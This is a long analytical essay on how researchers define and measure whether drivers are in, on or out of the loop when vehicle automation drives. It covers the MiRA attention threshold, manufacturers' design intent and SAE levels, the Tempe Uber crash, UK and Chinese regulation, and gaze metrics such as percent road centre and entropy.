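The best candidate for the missing threshold is Minimum Required Attention (MiRA), which Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström published in 2017. They found existing definitions of inattention hard to apply, and either too strict or dependent on hindsight. MiRA is based instead on what a driver needs to know. Kircher and Ahlström assume that people try to drive well enough rather than as well as they can, and that they can partly set their own pace, for instance by slowing down before they look away. A driver is attentive if she takes in enough information to form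 and maintain a "good enough" picture of the situation, and inattentive if she takes in less, whether or not she is doing something else at the same time.

To apply MiRA, a researcher works out in advance where the driver has to look. Ahlström and colleagues give the example of a driver who is approaching a junction and wants to go straight across. The road layout, the traffic rules and her intended route together determine that she must check for traffic from the right and from the left. Each direction is a target area with its own zone, the stretch of her path within which she has to make the check. She looks to the right and sees a cyclist riding away from the junction. A researcher recording what drivers look at would write down "bicyclist". Under MiRA, she has checked for traffic from the right, and the same look would count if the road were empty, because she also needs to know when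 there is no traffic. She must still look left before she reaches the junction.

Once a driver has checked everything she needs to in time, she can use her spare capacity to look at a shop window or even her phone. Another driver might look straight ahead all the way across the junction and still be inattentive, even though she never looks at a phone. In the invented drive, typing the message on the main road puts the driver out of the loop because it makes her miss the slowing cars, but reading a single word on an empty, straight road might not put her out of the loop.

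The researcher fixes the requirements in advance, so nobody has to search the scene after a crash for something the driver failed to notice. This avoids the hindsight that Dekker objected to in judgements about lost situation awareness.

There is good evidence that drivers have spare capacity, and that the amount varies. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covers 57 studies in which researchers briefly blocked the driver's view, for example with a visor or with glasses that turn opaque. In a simulated motorway bend with other traffic, drivers whose view stayed blocked avoided a crash for about seven seconds on average. Drivers who could choose when to drive without seeing did so for less of the time at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and on sharper bends. They also differed widely in similar conditions. Kujala and colleagues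 therefore doubt that any fixed limit on how long a driver may look away can be right for all drivers and roads.

Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2021), in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, turned parts of MiRA into software called AttenD2.0. The program keeps a separate counter, or buffer, for each place the driver has to check, such as the road ahead, each mirror and the instruments. A buffer fills while she looks at that place and drains while she looks elsewhere. If any buffer empties, the program classifies her as inattentive.

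Suppose the buffer for the road ahead holds two seconds' worth of attention, and fills and drains at the same rate. A driver looks at her phone for 1.5 seconds, leaving 0.5 seconds in the buffer. She looks up for half a second, which refills it to 1.0, and then returns to the phone. One second later the buffer is empty. Neither glance at the phone lasted two seconds, but she looked at the road too briefly between them. The rates also change with the situation. Near a slip road, where other cars may join, the driver has to check the sides and mirrors more often, while at a lower speed she has less need to check the speedometer. Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher tested the program in a simulator with 16 bus drivers, using it to make sure they were attentive before they took back control from an automated bus.

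An empty buffer is an exact threshold only because the programmer chose the numbers that define it. Ahlström and his co-authors acknowledge in their paper on eye tracking that there is no straightforward way to determine when a driver has sampled enough. Experiments that block the view don't settle this either. Kujala and colleagues note that a crash while the driver cannot see shows that she had taken in too little, but she could also have taken in too little and not crashed. They recommend MiRA as a starting point mainly for requirements that come from the road layout and the traffic rules. It is much harder to specify in advance how often she must check on a motorcyclist whose speed and path keep changing.

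A second difficulty is that looking at something is different from taking in information about it. Drivers take in a good deal through peripheral vision, which no method can directly measure on a real road. A driver may therefore know about a car in the next lane that she has never looked at directly. She may also look at every target area in time but understand nothing, like the driver whose mind is on her message. MiRA specifies what she needs to sample to form an adequate picture, whereas Merat and colleagues require her to have the picture. There is therefore good reason to say that she is not monitoring if she falls short of MiRA's minimum, but meeting it does not establish that she is.

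The theory also needs extending before it can cover a driver who supervises automation. Kujala and colleagues report that adaptive cruise control and lane keeping reduce how often drivers need to look at the road. That finding concerns keeping the car in its lane and at a safe distance. A supervisor also has to catch the system's mistakes, and she cannot tell from the road layout and traffic rules where the camera is likely to lose the lane markings. AttenD2.0's designers say it can be adapted to different levels of automation, but their bus drivers were preparing to drive again, which is an easier case to specify. For now, MiRA is more useful as a minimum, below which a driver is clearly out of the loop, than as the boundary between on the loop and out of it.

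### How later papers use the terms

Merat and colleagues hoped that a common definition would make studies easier to compare. That depends on whether other researchers use it in the same way, and several recent papers do not.

Monsaingeon and colleagues define the out-of-the-loop phenomenon as "a temporary disengagement from the control and the monitoring loops", a definition they attribute to a paper by Carsten and Martens. It requires a driver to lose both. This makes no difference for someone using a Level 2 system that does all the steering and speed control, since she has already given up control and is out of the loop if she stops monitoring. But a driver who texts while steering an ordinary car would no longer count as out of the loop.

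Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025) also deal with Level 2 in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*. They write that reduced control of the vehicle "and/or ineffective monitoring" is thought to take drivers out of the loop. Natasha Merat was the lead author of the shared definition, so the looser wording has stayed in use since the paper in which it appeared beside the strict one. Taken literally, the looser wording puts every user of a Level 2 system out of the loop, however closely they watch. Lee and colleagues, who also include Merat, cite the 2018 paper for the statement that people driving manually have to remain "in the control loop", which uses "loop" in the engineering sense.

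Other researchers apply the term to Level 3, where the driver does not have to monitor. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, write that other tasks can put drivers in an out-of-the-loop state in which awareness falls and response times rise, so their description of the state includes its consequences. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested whether a peppermint scent could support an audible takeover request. They describe an "out-of-the-loop transition problem" for drivers who no longer have continuous control. Yet they call the Level 3 driver's role "supervisory monitoring", and their participants did basic road monitoring for 20 minutes with no other task. Participants who monitored properly were on the loop by the 2018 definition, even though a Level 3 system would have allowed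 them to read.

Taken literally, these usages give different answers for the same drivers:

| What takes a driver out of the loop | Texting while steering by hand | Hands off, watching the road | Hands off, reading a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not monitoring (Merat and colleagues, formal definition) | Out | On | Out |
| Losing both control and monitoring (Monsaingeon and colleagues) | Not out | Not out | Out |
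| Losing either or both (Arabian and colleagues) | Out | Out | Out |
| Losing continuous control (Wang and colleagues) | Not out | Out | Out |

The papers agree only that a driver who has given up the controls and is reading her phone is out of the loop. A handful of papers cannot show how common each usage is, and most of these mention the term only in passing, in experiments about something else. But the differences, including those within Merat's own group, suggest that researchers have adopted the vocabulary more readily than the definition. To compare two studies of "out-of-the-loop" drivers, a reader still has to look up who was steering, what the researchers asked the drivers to watch, and whether the drivers watched it.

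## Why the concept depends on what the manufacturer requires of the driver

The definitions of in, on and out of the loop describe what a driver is doing, but not whether she should be doing something else. A driver reading a novel is out of the loop whether a Level 3 feature is driving her through a queue or a Level 2 feature is steering along a motorway, but she is neglecting a task only with the Level 2 feature. To distinguish these cases, Merat and colleagues use the manufacturer's design intent, which covers what the feature is built to do and what the manufacturer requires of its user.

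### The scope rule

According to Merat and colleagues, out-of-the-loop "issues" arise only with automation whose design intent includes physical control, or monitoring and supervision, by a human. The driver may supervise too little while such a mode is on, or problems may appear when the car switches between that mode and either manual driving or automation that needs no supervision. If the design intent does not require supervision and the system loses control of the car or hits something, they say the event "cannot be considered a human factors issue" and exclude it from their paper.

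The rule separates a driver's state from whether that state is a problem, which also depends on what the manufacturer requires of her. The driver reading a novel in the queue has lost track of the traffic as thoroughly as the one reading on the open motorway. She might be just as slow to respond to a lorry stopped across her lane, but the Level 3 feature is supposed to deal with it.

This affects what an investigator asks after a crash. If a Level 2 car runs into the lorry while the driver is reading, the investigator needs to know why she was not watching, what the manufacturer had told her, and whether anything in the car encouraged her to look away. If a Level 3 car runs into the lorry while she is reading, in conditions it was designed for and without first asking her to take over, the investigator needs to know why the system missed the lorry.

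### A right and a duty

The rule is based on a division of labour between manufacturers and human factors researchers. Merat and colleagues write that manufacturers have "a right and a duty to specify the proper use" of a feature, including whether the user must monitor the road and the automation, and how much physical control she must keep. Researchers then investigate how people depart from that specification, for example by picking up a phone when they should be supervising.

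Merat and colleagues do not argue for this at length, but there are good reasons for it. The manufacturer has the duty because it knows things about the car that the driver cannot. A driver cannot tell by looking at her car that its camera loses the lane markings in low sun, but the manufacturer has tested it and can warn her. The manufacturer has the right because it may have built a feature that needs no watching, in which case a researcher has no grounds for calling users negligent for not watching. Finally, without some specification of what the driver must do, nobody could say what counts as misuse.

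Drivers are not always at fault when they depart from the rule. Merat and colleagues list several possible causes of unintended use, including poor instructions, misleading marketing, wrong expectations, and a design that encourages it. If a car steers without error for an hour while the driver's hands are in her lap, she has a reason to stop watching, even if the manual tells her not to.

### Roles and levels in the SAE standard

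SAE International makes a similar distinction, since its standard uses the roles that a system's design assigns. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

SAE calls the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car a "fallback-ready user" and defines her as someone who is able to drive and is receptive to a request to intervene. SAE still counts a user who has "improperly fallen asleep" as the fallback-ready user, even though she doesn't literally meet this definition, because the definition describes what the system requires of her, whatever she is currently able to do.

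SAE illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm. People notice an alarm when it goes off, even though they have not been monitoring it. Similarly, SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but not if the glass falls out of a door mirror.

A feature's level also depends on design intent. According to SAE, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it, usually based on what it learned during design, development and testing. One bad performance does not change the level. If a manufacturer designs a feature to drive anywhere (Level 5) and the feature then meets a road it can't handle, it is still a Level 5 feature, but one with a deficiency.

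A manufacturer still cannot assign a feature any level it likes. SAE says, for example, that a feature which sometimes relies on a remote person to take over does not meet the definition of Level 4. But it also describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and says that they impose no requirements and imply no judgement about performance. A researcher who knows that a feature is Level 3 therefore knows what the manufacturer expects of the user, but not whether people can meet that expectation. The scope rule goes further than SAE by using design intent to decide which failures count as human factors problems.

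### Applying the rule

The table shows what follows from the rule if the person in the car reads her phone.

| What is driving | What the design requires of her | Her state | Is it a problem under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Steer and supervise | Out of the loop | Yes |
| Level 2, hands on the wheel | Hold the wheel and supervise | Out of the loop | Yes |
| Level 2, hands off | Supervise | Out of the loop | Yes |
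| Level 3, before a takeover request | Stay receptive | Out of the loop, by design | No |
| Level 3, after a takeover request | Resume driving | Out of the loop until she responds | Depends on how one reads the rule |
| Driverless taxi | Nothing | Out of the loop, by design | No |
| Software added by the owner | Whatever the software's maker specifies | Out of the loop | Yes, if the maker requires supervision |

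A driver who is reading is out of the loop and misusing the car with either kind of Level 2 feature. A driver who watches the road with her hands in her lap is on the loop with either kind, because she is monitoring, but she is misusing the car only if the manufacturer requires her hands on the wheel. Departing from the design intent and being out of the loop can therefore each occur without the other.

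#### From Level 3 back to manual driving

The rule is least clear about the handover from Level 3 to manual driving, which is a problem because much research on automated driving studies that handover. Merat and colleagues include transitions into and out of "that mode", meaning a mode whose design intent includes human control or supervision. On a narrow reading, this must be a mode of the automation, so the rule excludes a change from Level 3 to manual driving: the Level 3 mode needs no supervision, and manual driving is not automation. On a broad reading, the rule covers the change because manual driving is itself a mode that requires human control.

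The broad reading fits the rest of their paper better. They discuss experiments on taking back control, and they call for studies of whether drivers can go safely from out of the loop to in the loop without first being on the loop. The broad reading also makes more sense, because the manufacturer of a Level 3 feature does require the user to respond and drive. If she is too slow, or brakes when she should have steered, she has failed at a task the manufacturer gave her.

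Even on the broad reading, the rule does not quite cover the sleeping user. She is breaking the requirement to stay receptive, but the rule mentions only control, monitoring and supervision, so her sleep becomes an issue under it only when the car issues a takeover request. A simpler rule would be that out-of-the-loop problems can arise wherever the design gives a person something to do, including answering an alert.

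#### Several modes in one trip

A car may have features at several levels of automation. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The level at any moment depends on which feature is engaged, so the term "a Level 3 car" is misleading, and a driver's duties can change several times during one trip.

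Suppose that the driver with the novel reaches the end of the queue, and her car prompts her to resume supervision rather than take over the steering. The Level 3 feature switches off and the Level 2 feature switches on. The car keeps steering and adjusting its speed, and the wheel gives her no physical sign of the change, but she now has to watch the road. If she misses the message and goes on reading, she is misusing the system, even though reading was acceptable a minute earlier.

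Merat and colleagues expect many vehicles, perhaps most, to have systems with several modes, and say that either the system or the driver may change the mode during a trip. They conclude that the driver needs to be able to see and understand which state the automation is in. The scope rule covers the change in this example because the car is entering a supervised mode. A researcher studying this change would need a record of which feature was on at each moment and where the driver was looking.

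#### Taxis and the people who watch over them

A passenger in a driverless taxi is the simplest case. She has no role in operating the car, so she can read or sleep, and a crash is the operator's or manufacturer's responsibility. The labels fit her badly. If she nervously watches the traffic from the back seat, the formal definition puts her on the loop, because she is monitoring the driving situation without physically controlling the car. The definitions are meant for drivers, and the scope rule is one way to explain why they tell us little about passengers.

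Someone may still have a supervising role when the driver's seat is empty. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards (2026)*, a guide whose compiler used language models and consulted experts in China, describes rules that Shanghai published in November 2026 for vehicles on test or demonstration. The city requires one remote safety officer for each vehicle by default, but with approval an officer may look after up to three. If the operator relies on the officer to notice trouble, it matters whether she is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues wrote about people inside vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to her.

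#### Software from another maker

Some owners install driving software that the carmaker did not supply, such as openpilot. The carmaker's manual may then describe a feature that is no longer running. SAE's standard makes the manufacturer of the feature, rather than of the car, responsible for setting the feature's automation level and defining its proper use. So if the software company tells users to supervise, they are supervising drivers, and the scope rule applies to them.

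This establishes whose instructions count, but those instructions may still be inadequate. The software company may not know how a particular car's brakes or steering motor behave at their limits, while the carmaker knows that but did not design the software. If an owner alters open-source code, for example to remove a warning, it becomes unclear who the manufacturer is. If the owner is treated as the manufacturer and writes her own specification, hardly any use she makes of the system could count as misuse, even if it endangers other road users.

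### The Tempe crash

The scope rule is hard to apply to a death that occurred about six weeks before Merat and colleagues submitted their paper. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Uber was developing the system for use without a driver, but employed someone to sit behind the wheel during the tests.

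The US accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), describes the sequence. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was specified to handle. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in.

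The operator was looking down towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The Uber operator was neither controlling the car nor monitoring, so she was out of the loop, but it is less clear whether the scope rule covers her. SAE International says that a feature's level follows its production design intent, meaning how the finished feature is supposed to work. A Level 4 feature should therefore not be reclassified as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it during development. If "design intent" in the scope rule means the same thing, Uber's design required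 no human supervision, and the operator's inattention was not a human factors issue.

That conclusion can't be right, since the operator was there to supervise and the system depended on her to brake. The level of a feature is separate from the role of the person using it. SAE's point concerns only the level, and SAE acknowledges that the test driver has to supervise. Merat and colleagues define design intent partly as how a human user should use the equipment, and on that night in Tempe the equipment needed a human to watch the road. The scope rule gives a sensible answer when it is applied to the system that was on the road and the job the company had given the operator, but not when the answer is taken from the SAE level.

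The Tempe crash also shows that requiring operators to supervise does little by itself to keep them attentive. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that has been working well. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective countermeasures, and had overseen its operators poorly. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, so the car relied more on its operator to prevent a crash than an ordinary Volvo would have.

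### When the design expects too much

The scope rule takes the manufacturer's requirements as given. These requirements may be unrealistic, as Merat and colleagues partly concede. They say that at higher levels of automation, the design takes the driver out of the loop based on how the system should behave. In practice, they add, the system's actual behaviour may mean that the driver has to stay on the loop to be receptive to a request to take over.

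This concession could mean that the system is worse than its designers intended, so someone has to watch for its mistakes. In that case the manufacturer should improve the feature or tell people to supervise it. It could also mean that the system works as intended but people who have not been supervising it cannot resume driving quickly enough. In that case the assumption about people is wrong, and better cameras will not fix it. Researchers can find out which explanation is right only by studying Level 3 users. This is another reason to reject the narrow reading of the scope rule, which would exclude those users and the evidence they could provide against the assumption.

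Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, goes further and argues that Level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, is not worth building. Inagaki (2018), in *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for, and whom is it for?"), presents his and Thomas Sheridan's analysis of what should happen when a driver does not respond to a request to take over. Under SAE's basic scheme, the automation switches off a certain time after the request, which leaves nobody driving if the driver has not responded.

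Inagaki and Sheridan compare this timed release with an alternative in which the system lets go only after confirming that the driver has taken over, and otherwise brings the car towards a safe stop. Let *p* be the probability that she takes over in time, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit of the system dealing with the situation itself, and *c* the cost of having nobody in control. The expected value of each design is then:

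- timed release: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- release on confirmation: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Release on confirmation is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are positive, this difference is above zero unless every driver always responds (*p* = 1). A third design lets the system keep control if the driver refuses the request, but still switches the system off if she doesn't respond. It ranks between the other two. The worst design asks her to take over and gives up control almost immediately.

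The comparison assumes that drivers respond equally often under timed release and release on confirmation. They may respond less often under release on confirmation, since a driver who knows that the car will stay in control has less reason to stop reading her book. If many more drivers ignored the request and the car often had to stop on a busy motorway, release on confirmation would lose some of its advantage. But responses would have to fall a lot before timed release, which can leave the car uncontrolled, became the better option.

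Inagaki argues that the preferred design fits neither Level 3 in SAE's 2016 edition, where the driver is supposed to deal with the situation, nor Level 4, where the system does not need the driver to respond. The 2014 edition had a level that matched the design, and he argues that SAE should either restore that level or widen Level 3.

The 2021 edition answers part of this criticism. SAE International now says explicitly that a Level 3 feature may stop the car safely by itself in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder. The vehicle may also have a separate function that stops it in its lane if the user does not respond. Either capability can prevent the car from being left with nobody in control, but SAE requires neither at Level 3. A feature that can always reach a safe stop without help counts as Level 4, where the user is a passenger.

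Inagaki also doubts that the job itself is reasonable, and asks whether anyone can concentrate on work, or relax, after being told to be ready for a takeover request at any moment. If the car gives ten seconds' notice at 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres while the user puts down what she is doing, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. If the manufacturer requires this of her, researchers applying the scope rule will count a failure as a departure from proper use. They should also ask whether ordinary people could meet the requirement.

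### Names, advertisements and convenient labels

A manufacturer may require one thing in the manual and suggest another in its advertising. Tesla, for example, sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that drivers have to supervise, and only later added the word "Supervised" to the name. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver, cars whose user is not driving, and cars in which automation does any part of the driving.

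In a letter to SAE, the American car manufacturers' association Auto Innovators (2022) said it was increasingly concerned that consumers and policymakers did not understand the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, particularly in the driver's responsibility. The association has little reason to exaggerate customers' confusion about its members' products, although it does have an interest in how people describe them.

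If the manual says "supervise" but the advertisement shows a driver gazing at the scenery, it is better to say that the design still requires supervision, because the system depends on it. The car's name and advertising are then evidence about why people fail to supervise. If the advertisement instead changed the design intent or made it ambiguous, a driver who believed it and read her phone would be using the car properly. Her inattention would fall outside the scope of human factors research, even though the car still could not cope without her. Treating supervision as required keeps her inattention within that scope as misuse, while leaving the company partly responsible for it.

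According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that provides remedies for false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, performance or use. The guidance also covers crashes involving both driver fault and a vehicle defect. In late August, four Chinese agencies had begun a year of inspections that include checking whether marketing matches what vehicles can do.

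A more serious worry is that a manufacturer could put a foreseeable human problem outside the concept's scope by changing what it requires of drivers. Suppose a company knows that its feature occasionally misses stationary vehicles and that drivers sometimes notice them in time. If the company declares that the feature needs no supervision, a collision is no longer a human factors issue under the scope rule, even if most drivers would have prevented it had the company told them to watch.

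A company that declares that nobody needs to supervise its system can no longer blame the driver when the system fails and is left with a defective machine, so it gains less from the declaration than it might seem. It is more tempting to call a feature Level 2, build it so that it hardly ever needs help, and then point to the driver's duty to supervise whenever it fails. Researchers can still study that case under the scope rule, because supervision is part of the design intent, and they can show that the company was relying on people to do something they predictably don't do.

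Level 3 gives a manufacturer more latitude, because it can promise users that they need not monitor the system and still blame them for responding late. The scope rule provides no way to check any of these claims. It relies on the design intent stated by the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from how that intent is chosen.

### When the state decides

A government can check a manufacturer's claim that a vehicle drives itself before letting people rely on it. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives this decision to a minister. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature its designers intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately.

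The Act therefore keeps the manufacturer's intention as one condition and adds proof of capability as another. A car like Uber's, which depended on a person to brake, could not pass. If a vehicle passes and the minister authorises it, the person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence through the way it drives while the feature is on. She can lose this immunity if she fails to take over in the time allowed after the car signals her to do so. Being out of the loop by design becomes a legal position as well as a description of her state, and she does not have to rely on a company's assurance that she may look away. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it needs further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

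China also checks capability, though as of November 2026 its definitions of the levels still come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. Like SAE's standard, the taxonomy relies partly on design, since a feature's designers determine the conditions in which it may operate. But it also sets technical requirements for each level, so others can test a manufacturer's claim that its feature is Level 4. A Level 4 system must recognise when it is about to leave its operating conditions, and must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk if the user does not respond.

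In July 2026, China issued a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which applies from July 2027. Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, reports for the news agency Xinhua that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and that each new model must pass tests of what it can do. Liu (2026), in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布，适用搭载L3、L4级系统车辆*, adds that manufacturers must tell users what the system cannot do and who is responsible for what. This makes Merat and colleagues' "duty to specify" a legal duty. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a separate mandatory standard for Level 2 features, which includes requirements for training users, applies from January 2027.

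At Level 3, the Chinese standard comes close to the design that Inagaki preferred. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told Tang that the user must remain able to take over and must respond promptly when asked. The system also needs a strategy for minimising risk, which at Level 3 aims to move the car to the side of the road and stop it there, so the user is not the only safeguard.

The standard also limits what a manufacturer may allow the driver to do, because the car has to check that she is fit to take over, using at least two signs such as closed eyes or a lowered head. A driver reading a book in her lap lowers her head, which the car could count as a sign that she is unfit. Depending on how carmakers apply the requirement, she may have to hold the book up to read while out of the loop by design.

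## Measuring control and monitoring while the automation is on

A camera that detects closed eyes or a lowered head may not flag a driver who holds her book up to read. Checking for these signs helps a researcher judge whether she could take over, but it shows little about whether she is following the traffic and nothing about whether she is steering. The researcher has to measure monitoring and steering separately to classify her as in, on or out of the loop.

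Merat and colleagues distinguish vehicle sensors, which assess how far the driver is in physical control, from sensors or observers directed at the driver, which assess how closely she is monitoring. A study needs both, because vehicle sensors alone cannot show that a driver is out of the loop, and a record of the driver's eyes alone cannot show whether an attentive driver is in the loop or on the loop.

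In manual driving, researchers can often infer the driver's state from the car's motion, because a distracted driver weaves more or lets the speed drift. They can't do this when automation controls the car's lane position and speed. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, point out that when adaptive cruise control regulates the car's speed, that speed doesn't indicate the driver's state. They add that measures taken from the vehicle become less relevant with each task the car takes over, whereas measures of the driver's body and behaviour remain usable.

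### Hands and feet

For most of a drive, researchers can tell who has control from the record of which feature is on. They need wheel and pedal sensors for shared steering, brief corrections by the driver, and the seconds around a change of mode. Each of the usual signals can suggest that the driver has control when the driver does not, or fail to show it when the driver does.

| Signal | What it registers | False sign of control | Control it misses |
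|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force that the driver applies to the wheel | The weight of an arm, or of an object hung on the rim, pulls the wheel to one side | She holds the wheel lightly on a straight road and has nothing to correct |
| Capacitive sensing | Electrical change when a hand comes close to the rim | A hand rests on a wheel that the car is turning | She steers in thick gloves |
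| Pedal position | How far she presses the pedal | Her foot leans on a pedal without her meaning to change speed | She lifts off both pedals on purpose and lets the car slow down |

Many Level 2 cars check for hands on the wheel (Cabrall, 2020), and cars may warn drivers or lock them out of the automated mode based on wheel sensors or cameras. This check may be a useful reminder, but it does not measure physical control, because a hand can rest on the wheel without steering.

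A researcher can compare the driver's torque with the movement of the wheel to tell whether she is steering or only resting her hands on it. Torque multiplied by the speed at which the wheel turns gives the power she puts in. This power is positive when she pushes the wheel the way it is turning, and negative when the motor turns the wheel and drags her hands along. The test fails when she holds the wheel still against the motor, because the speed is then zero even though she is intervening, so the researcher must also check the size of the torque.

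### Summarising where a driver looks

Most studies of monitoring use cameras that track the driver's eyes. A camera that records gaze direction 60 times a second takes 72,000 measurements in a 20-minute drive, and researchers reduce these to a few numbers in three main ways.

Percent road centre is the share of time that the driver's gaze falls within a circle around the road ahead. The circle's radius varies between studies. One experiment described below uses 6° and another uses 8°, which correspond to about 5.3 and 7.0 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The larger circle covers almost 1.8 times the area of the smaller one, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

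Gaze dispersion is the standard deviation of the gaze angle, which researchers calculate separately for horizontal and vertical movement. It does not require defining a circle, but it does not show what the driver looked at.

Gaze entropy measures how evenly she spreads her gaze over different areas of the scene. If *p* is the share of time she spends on an area, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the areas. *H* is zero if she looks at only one area and rises as she divides her time more evenly between more of them. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) calls this stationary gaze entropy.

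Three invented drivers show how these numbers can mislead. Each spends 70 per cent of her time looking at the road centre.

| Share of time | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road centre | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Central mirror | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Left mirror | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Dashboard | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Phone | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| Passenger | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Bag on the back seat | 0 | 0 | 10% |
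| Entropy | 1.36 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.36 bits |

Percent road centre does not distinguish the three drivers, although only A checks her mirrors. Entropy distinguishes A from B but has the same value for A and C, even though C's glances away from the road centre are unrelated to the traffic, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares and not the area each belongs to. Researchers who report only a summary number therefore leave out whether a driver was looking at a mirror or a phone.

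A second kind of entropy describes the order of the glances. Gaze transition entropy is

*H*ₜ = −Σₖ *p*ₖ Σₗ *p*ₖₗ log₂ *p*ₖₗ

where, if the researcher counts only shifts from one area to another, *p*ₖ is the share of shifts that start in area *k*, and *p*ₖₗ is the probability that such a shift ends in area *l*. Suppose driver A always looks back at the road after checking a mirror or the dashboard, and then chooses equally often among those three. Half her shifts start from the road, and each of these has three equally likely destinations, so her transition entropy is ½ × log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. Driver B only alternates between the road and her phone, which makes every shift predictable and gives her zero. The same review treats a high number of shifts between areas as typically a sign of attentiveness to the surrounding traffic, but driver B could make a great many shifts without looking at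 anything except the road ahead and her messages.

### How gaze changes when the car drives

In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) had 49 people drive the same 55 miles (88.5 km) of simulated motorway three times, for about 45 minutes each time. The first drive was manual. In the second, 25 people had adaptive cruise control and 24 had a lane-keeping system that steered. In the third, everyone had both. The drivers could read, eat, put on makeup, do puzzles or watch a DVD whenever they felt comfortable. The researchers told them that the systems were completely reliable, but also told them to take as much care as they would on a real road.

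As automation increased, the drivers spent less time looking at the central region, a circle with a radius of 6°. They spent much of that time looking left instead, where the DVD screen was. However, the 24 people who never switched on the DVD also looked at the centre less as automation increased, so the DVD cannot explain the whole change.

Drivers with lane keeping seemed to turn away from the road one stage earlier than those with cruise control. The gap between the groups in time spent looking at the road centre was 0.23 standard deviations in the manual drive and 0.45 in the highly automated one. For the DVD, it rose from 0.15 to 0.48 and then to 0.51. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Carsten and colleagues suggest that steering requires the driver to watch the road ahead continually, while keeping a steady speed on an open motorway requires little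 more than a check on the car in front. If they are right, which half of physical control the driver gives up matters, and a study should not group cruise control with lane keeping just because SAE puts both at Level 1.

Carsten and colleagues gave everyone the drives in the same order because they wanted to see how experience with one system carried over to the next. Some of the change may therefore come from boredom with the road or growing confidence, though they measured how much the drivers' eyelids closed and found no consistent increase in fatigue. Their moving circle could also make drivers appear more attentive than they were, because they centred it on the direction in which the driver had looked most often during a 60-second window. If a driver watched the film for most of a minute, this rule, applied literally, would move the circle onto the DVD screen and count the film as the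 centre of the road.

Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, measured gaze dispersion instead. Their 60 participants each made two simulated motorway drives of about 20 minutes, one manual and one with Level 2 automation, with the order balanced across drivers. With a clear view of the road, the standard deviation of side-to-side gaze was 8.35° under automation and 6.92° in manual driving. This is consistent with Carsten and colleagues' finding that drivers look around more when automation is on.

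For 90 seconds in each automated stretch, the four groups of drivers had different views. One group of 15 drivers kept a clear view, a second looked through a light fog, and a third faced an opaque grey screen. The fourth faced the same grey screen with puzzles and general-knowledge questions written on it. The car also hid its automation displays, but drivers could bring them back for two seconds by pulling a lever.

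Drivers facing the plain grey screen scanned from side to side about as widely as those who could see the road. They had no traffic to monitor, so wide scanning alone is not evidence of monitoring. They also moved their eyes up and down more than any other group, apparently between the screen and the dashboard while they waited for the view to return. Drivers in light fog looked almost entirely at the road centre. A narrow gaze may therefore mean that a driver is straining to see, or reading a puzzle in front of her, as the fourth group did.

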